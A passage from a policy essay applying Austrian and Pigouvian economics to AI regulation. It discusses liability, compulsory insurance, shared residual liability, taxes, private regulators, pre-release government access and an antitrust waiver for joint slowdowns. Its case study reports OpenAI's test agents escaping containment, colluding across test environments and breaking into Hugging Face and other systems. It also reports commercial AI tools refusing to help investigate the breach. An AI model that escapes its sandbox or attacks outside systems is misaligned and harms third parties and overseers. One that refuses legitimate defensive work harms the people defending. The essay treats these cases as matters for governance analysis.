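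That would be a decisive objection to a government that tried to run the whole supply chain. But a regulator can test a finished AI system without knowing how to mine cobalt, just as the factory town can tax soot without knowing how to clean a chimney.

Marinho also warns that complicated rules favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. He compares AI regulation with Brazil's computer law of the 1980s, which reserved the home market for Brazilian firms and left customers with obsolete machines. The comparison fits rules that would shut out newcomers by requiring certificates, but it fits less well with a rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign systems, because Brazil's law caused its trouble by keeping out better foreign machines.

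Marinho would rely on reputation, contracts, competition, voluntary standards and lawsuits after the harm instead of such rules. A contract binds only the people who sign it, and a lawsuit does little to deter a firm worth $800 billion from risking $5,000 billion of harm. Marinho describes Acemoglu's wish to act before harm becomes irreversible, but responds by contrasting hypothetical future risks with the real and immediate cost of regulation. He also reports preliminary evidence that places with fewer restrictions attract more investment. They probably do, but investment figures don't include harm to outsiders.

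At Davos in 2026, Milei described AI as a twenty-first-century pin factory, a new source of increasing returns. He said the most responsible thing states could do was "to stop bothering those who are creating a better world". He dismissed fears of dystopia as "nonsense", arguing that the size of the market limits increasing returns and that AI projects need real resources, which are also limited.

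Those limits apply to how much AI people will build and buy, not to the harm that one system can do. Milei uses the pin factory to argue that increasing returns produce concentrated industries, which is hard to reconcile with Depp and Marinho's faith in competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would find a concentrated AI industry reassuring in some cases, because fewer firms may race less recklessly, but Milei dismissed the fear of a reckless race.

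### Hayek on both sides

Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison begin with Austrian ideas and still want AI to have guardrails. In *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* (*Review of Austrian Economics*, 2025), they agree that AI has developed well through experiment and cooperation that nobody directed. But they point out that conspiracy networks and violent militias also grow without a central plan, and argue that AI strengthens these "perverse" emergent orders by making persuasive messages cheaper and spreading them further.

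This corrects the tendency to assume that whatever grows spontaneously is good. Kirzner had made a similar concession about villagers who crowd into a city. Wood and colleagues recommend private governance and "soft law" (standards and guidelines that courts don't enforce), with different levels of government free to try different approaches. Soft law suits a fast-changing technology because guidelines are easier to revise than statutes.

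The weakness of a voluntary code is that nobody has to follow it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, so voluntary rules do exist in practice. But they also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. If Polborn is right that the most reckless competitor determines how much risk everybody takes, a code that most developers follow may achieve very little. It would work better against ordinary mistakes, because a company that ignored the code would lose customers.

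Acemoglu, by contrast, draws on Hayek in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate to argue that people who value decentralisation may need to embrace regulation. He reads Hayek's essay on knowledge as a case for decentralisation in general, of which the market is one form. He rejects the idea that AI could make central planning work, partly because planners may use good information badly. Stalin, he writes, knew enough to extract grain from Ukraine while millions starved. His case for regulation is that AI also concentrates information in a few private companies, and he finds it easy to imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model.

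Hayek's worry reasonably extends to private power, within limits. Hayek wanted people who know the local facts to make the decisions, and a farmer who asks a chatbot about blight still decides what to plant. Acemoglu feared that Google and Microsoft would dominate, but Choi and colleagues describe fierce competition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They also note, however, that most systems now derive from a few models and may inherit the same faults, which supports Acemoglu's concern despite the competition.

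His remedy, breaking up the largest developers, may conflict with the race model. It would spread power more widely, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous. A government could not reduce both dangers simply by choosing the number of firms.

### Odds that nobody can calculate

An Austrian can fairly object that the models contain numbers nobody has measured. Mises would have refused to give a probability to an event like an AI catastrophe, and the table of starting chances shows how much the results depend on that one figure. A government that announced a 43-year timetable based on this calculation would be claiming far more knowledge than it had.

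But if nobody can calculate a risk, nobody can say that it is small. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, uncertainty about the size of the damage strengthens the case for delay, as long as people can learn something by waiting. Any chance of very large damage is then a reason to wait longer, even if the expected damage is small.

Most of the Austrian remedies work by correcting mistakes. Customers leave, victims sue, and entrepreneurs notice what went wrong and offer something better. These remedies can improve chatbots powerfully, and they often act faster than officials do. But they don't help someone who never bought an AI product and dies in an attack that one made possible, because that person can't switch to a competitor or collect damages.

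Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Marinho points out that American drug regulators save some patients from bad medicines while others die waiting for good ones, and that people rarely count the second group. If AI would speed up the search for cures, a rule that slows AI down will cause some deaths. Acemoglu and Lensman include the cost of delay only as lost output, which grows by a percentage point or two a year. Someone who expects AI to save many lives soon would need a much larger figure, which would be as much a guess as the 20%.

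## When regulating AI is warranted

Officials have to decide what to do about AI before economists settle their dispute, but they can still use it, because each side raises questions that the other tends to skip:

1. Who bears the harm, and did they agree to the risk?
2. Did anybody violate their rights?
3. Can a court reach the wrongdoer? The victims have to find out who harmed them, prove it and collect the money.
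4. Can anybody estimate the harm, at least well enough to say that a remedy is worth its cost?
5. Would a feasible rule do better than existing courts and markets, given what officials know and what they want?

If a court can't reach the wrongdoer, that is a reason to look beyond lawsuits, but there is still reason not to regulate if no feasible rule would do better.

### A break-in with a known victim

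In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. According to Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents in supposedly separate test environments had worked together.

Hugging Face had no part in the test. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI said its AI got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Running commands on someone else's machine against the owner's will is closer to trespass than soot pollution is.

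Rothbard held that only the individual who commits an invasion is liable, but an AI agent can't owe damages, so his rules still need a person to hold responsible. An Austrian could sensibly treat the agent like a dog or a machine, whose owner is strictly liable for what it does. California has settled part of the question of who is liable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a state law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed or used an AI from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm".

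The plaintiff in that case was a legal nonprofit, and OpenAI called its suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build defences. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

A follower of Rothbard would leave the matter there, because a right belongs to its owner, who may sue, bargain or forgive. But a bargain between the two companies would leave out everyone else OpenAI's tests put at risk. In November 2026 California sued on their behalf. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of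 health information, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state calls this a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the community at large. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

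The harm is hard to price. The $100 million Delangue requested was not an estimate of damage. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so the direct loss may have been small. California also complains that outsiders have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. That spending would be a minimum estimate of the harm, as the neighbours' spending on filters was for smoke.

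OpenAI changed its behaviour before any court ruled. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research systems. This supports Depp's view that companies fear for their reputations. But in late September Fortune reported that agents had escaped again and that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time.

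Reputation and lawsuits also work only when somebody finds out who caused the harm. Suppose that 80 escapes each do $1 million of harm, and the victims trace ten of them to the developer. The developer pays $10 million for $80 million of harm. A court could multiply the damages by eight to make up for this, but it would need to know how many escapes there had been, and the developer has that information. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents.

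The strongest case is therefore for a narrow rule that requires firms to record and report such escapes. Rothbard would object to imposing it on a firm that nobody had shown to have invaded anyone's person or property. But the courts he proposed would need these records more than most courts, because he wanted plaintiffs to prove their claims beyond reasonable doubt.

### Harm spread among many victims

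Suppose AI makes it cheaper to attack small businesses, and the number of break-ins in a country rises from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. Each break-in costs the victim $40,000, so the extra thousand do $40 million of harm. Another 100,000 businesses each spend $500 more a year on security, which adds $50 million and brings the total cost to $90 million.

The criminals plainly violate their victims' rights, but courts seldom reach them, because they hide their identities and often live abroad. A victim who sued an AI developer instead would have to show that the break-in would not have happened without AI, and two-thirds of the 3,000 break-ins would have happened anyway. Rothbard would reject such a suit even with that proof, for the same reason that he excused car makers from paying for the harm from exhaust.

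Sometimes no developer can help. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can then run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer who does this loses control of the model.

This harm is much easier to estimate than to sue over. Break-ins are numerous and fairly similar, so they come close to what Mises called class probability, and insurers and the police can count them.

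It is less clear which rule would help. A government could require companies that run models on their own computers to check who their customers are and block suspicious requests. Some criminals would then switch to models with published weights, and the government would be tempted to restrict those too, much as Mises predicted that controlling the price of milk would lead to further controls. Such restrictions might not get far in the United States, where Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models, according to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

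Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not tell an investigation from an attack. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 actions and help contain the breach. The case is a good example, in Hayek's terms, of a general safeguard failing in particular circumstances.

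Paying for defence looks more promising. Businesses can buy much of their security from competing firms, but many rely on the same free software, and a repair to it protects them all. If a repair costs $1 million and saves 200,000 businesses $20 each, it is worth $4 million, but no single business will pay for it. The flood bank poses the same problem, and Hayek accepted taxes for flood protection. Officials would need to know which flaws matter most, but security experts can judge that more easily than what AI should become.

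### Harm that no firm could pay for

Suppose an AI system helps somebody make and release a new virus. Nearly everyone is a possible victim. The release would clearly violate their rights, but until then the developer has only imposed a risk, and Rothbard would allow force only against an imminent attack. After the release, a court might identify the developer but could not collect the full damages. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A firm worth $800 billion could pay 5% of that.

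The probability is far harder to estimate than the size, and estimates of it differ tenfold, too much for a tax office to set a rate. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of the experts said 25% or more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, puts the risk between 10% and 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts it above 50%.

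Officials can decide on a single precaution without knowing whether the total risk is 1% or 25%. If a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, a precaution that costs $1 billion is worth taking as long as it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than one chance in 16,000. Officials do need evidence that the precaution works, and an Austrian should press them hard on this, because with stakes this large they can make almost any rule look worthwhile by assuming that it helps a little. Officials also have to count the benefits that the precaution delays.

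The table shows the answers for the three cases and what each school would advise. The earlier writers did not discuss modern AI, so the advice is inferred from their arguments.

| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Cheaper cyberattacks | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | One company, and others the agents reached | Thousands of businesses, a little each | Possibly everybody |
| Did anybody violate a right? | Yes | Yes, the criminals | Not until it happens |
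| Can a court reach the wrongdoer? | Yes, if the victim can trace the agents | Seldom | It can find the firm but not collect |
| Can anybody estimate the harm? | Roughly, afterwards | Yes, from many cases | Its size roughly, its probability hardly at all |
| Would a feasible rule do better? | Probably, if it only requires records and reports | Yes for shared defences, doubtful for limits on models | Perhaps, if the precautions work |
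| Rothbard's advice | Make OpenAI strictly liable to Hugging Face, which may settle | Pursue the criminals and buy private security | Wait for an imminent attack, and let firms insure if they wish |
| Hayek's advice | Enforce property rights under known rules | Use taxes to pay for shared defences | Ban specific dangerous conduct by a published rule that binds everyone |
| Pigou's advice | Charge for the harm to outsiders too | Subsidise defence, and charge developers if someone can trace the harm | Require precautions or insurance, if the government is fit to do it |

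### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a firm careless, but an insurer that inspects it can also make it more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose a firm would have ten accidents without insurance. If being insured adds three and the insurer's inspections prevent five, the firm has eight accidents, and insurance has made the public safer.

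Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers or made only superficial checks. For AI, the article recommends that governments make the few largest developers insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the developers would buy this cover from a single mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The article also recommends banning pure captives, insurers that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, though that company did not fund the research.

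Under this scheme, the insurer must know the risk well enough to set a premium and be able to check whether a developer is taking precautions. Officials need to know much less, only that the policy is genuine and that the insurer can pay. But the article praises markets for experimenting and gathering information, and a monopoly insurer has no rivals to reveal that its premium is wrong. Competing insurers might find better prices, or might undercut each other until nobody charged enough. A mutual is a reasonable compromise, because its members pay for each other's disasters and would object if one of them paid too little.

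### Shared residual liability

A mutual of AI developers can't pay out more than its members and any outside backers can supply. Friedman, a law student, proposes to draw on everything the members own. If one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for it, the others would have to cover the rest in proportion to how risky each is. He takes the idea from American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

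If the $800 billion firm with a 1% chance of doing $5,000 billion of harm had four rivals of the same size, victims could recover $4,000 billion under Friedman's rule, or 80% of their losses instead of 16%.

The rule also gives the other four firms a reason to help pay for the risky firm's precautions. The risky firm still expects to lose only $8 billion, so it would not spend $10 billion on its own to remove the danger. But each of the other firms now expects to lose $8 billion too. If each contributes $1 billion, the risky firm pays $6 billion to avoid an expected loss of $8 billion, and everyone gains. This is the kind of bargain Coase described, and it is possible because the law has put four companies that can bargain in the place of millions of potential victims who could not.

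Those companies also know far more than officials about how the fifth one works, which Friedman counts as a main advantage. He adds that the companies would have a reason to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Such tools are a public good, since a developer that releases one can hardly stop its rivals from copying it.

The government would still need courts that can establish who caused the catastrophe, and a formula for dividing the bill. Friedman suggests basing the formula on computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to observe, but they measure a firm's size better than its care, so a large, careful firm might owe more than a small, reckless one and could reduce its share only by shrinking.

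Friedman would normally make the responsible firm pay everything it has before the others pay anything, so that it can't be careless at their expense. But he worries about destroying a firm that may be close to an important advance in safety, and suggests that the others' payments could be loans that the firm repays. A harder problem is that the full bill in this example would bankrupt all five developers, and a government might well rescue them. If they expected a rescue, they would have little reason to watch each other.

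Rothbard would have rejected the whole scheme on moral grounds, because it makes firms pay for invasions that others commit. Following his objection would leave the victims with 16%.

### Taxes on AI

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three purposes for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to pass some of AI's gains to the people who bear its costs, and to pay for regulators. They note that governments already know how to collect taxes and that Congress can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes in the Senate.

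To discourage harm, a tax has to fall on something that rises and falls with it. A tax on soot does, because soot itself does the damage. Suppose that a third of the $90 million of harm from cyberattacks comes through models that developers run themselves, and that their customers send 300 billion requests a year. A tax that covered the $30 million would be a hundredth of a cent per request. A criminal who sent a million requests would pay $100, which is trivial next to the proceeds of one break-in. The tax would raise the $30 million almost entirely from honest people and prevent almost no harm.

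A fine for each attack that a developer should have blocked would be better targeted, but someone would have to trace the attack to a model and judge what the developer could have done to stop it. Guerreiro and colleagues show how a tax fails for catastrophes when the developer and the regulator disagree about how likely they are.

Taxes fit data centres better, because their electricity and water use can be metered. Faivre and Cen report that an Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Some of that increase is a transfer between buyers and sellers, like the price change caused by the second bakery. Customers have a stronger complaint when a utility builds lines for a data centre that then uses less power than planned, and the utility recovers the cost from them. Ohio addressed this without a tax by requiring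 large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. An Austrian could approve of the principle, since the firm that makes the plan bears its cost.

Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Cordato, who made a similar objection to taxing smoke, would agree.

### Licensed private regulators

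In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that the government decide what results it wants and license private companies to achieve them. The law would require AI developers to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would compete to find better or cheaper methods. The proposal applies Hayek's idea of competition as a process of discovery to regulation.

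The government would need to know whether a private regulator was succeeding, even if it did not know how to make AI safe. It could judge this for frequent harms. If criminals misuse the AI systems of one regulator's clients 12 times per million users and those of another's clients 30 times, officials have a reason to question the second regulator's licence. For catastrophes, both regulators would have no failures on record until one of them failed, so officials could not use their records to tell them apart beforehand.

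Developers would also be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by the sellers of the securities they rated, and they gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Threatening to revoke a regulator's licence helps only if officials can spot leniency before the harm occurs, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

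### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. It instructs the security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for voluntary reviews of unreleased models, Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government could have access to models up to 30 days before release. Under one clause, the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers this clause the most important part of the order. A writer for Just Security pointed out that compulsory licensing would have required authority under an existing law or a new one.

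Within two weeks the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center 2026), under export-control law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had used no formal tests and no agreed threshold of danger. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein described the government's letter as "standardless". Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad, so outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety. Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism.

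The framework was reportedly finalized in early August, but the government declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Access to models before release gives officials knowledge they would otherwise lack, and experts can build tests of hacking ability. For the scheme to work, officials must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and developers must know what will happen if theirs fails. The second condition takes little effort to meet. Agencies have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and criminals could learn from them, but they have no such reason to hide which models are covered or what happens if one fails. An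 unpublished rule fails Hayek's standard because nobody can foresee how it will apply. It is also no use to a Pigouvian, because developers can't respond to an incentive they don't know about.

### When the law blocks restraint

Milei advises looking for the state intervention behind any supposed market failure, and there is one in the race between AI developers. Rothbard and Milei would expect firms that lose by racing to escape the race by making a contract, but American antitrust law may forbid such a contract.

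On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later. The subscribers argue that if the companies agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, their subscriptions lose value. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

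OpenAI slowed down alone in August, so a unilateral slowdown is possible. But in July, senior staff at several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If antitrust law prevents a joint slowdown, it blocks the kind of voluntary contract that Austrians would expect developers to use. The law did not start the race, though, and abolishing it would not guarantee a good contract, since any developer who refused to sign could keep racing.

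The subscribers also have a point, because an agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers in a similar way to the bakers' agreement to raise the price of bread, which Rothbard defended. Suppose that four developers each cut their spending on better models by $4 billion a year. If they spend the money on safety, customers wait longer for improvements and everybody faces less risk. If they keep it, their combined profit rises by $16 billion a year and nobody is safer. They could make the same public announcement in either case, so whoever approves such an agreement has to see the accounts and the safety work.

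Friedman may be too hopeful in thinking that a genuine safety agreement would plausibly survive the "rule of reason", under which judges weigh what an agreement does to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because, it argued, cheap engineering was dangerous. The court refused to accept that competition itself was a threat to safety. A judge who followed that decision might count the subscribers' losses but not the deaths a disaster would cause.

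Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver could cover tests and pauses, exclude prices, and require the companies to let antitrust officials inspect their books. An Austrian could support it because it would remove a state obstacle to a voluntary contract, and a Pigouvian because it would protect people outside the market. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.
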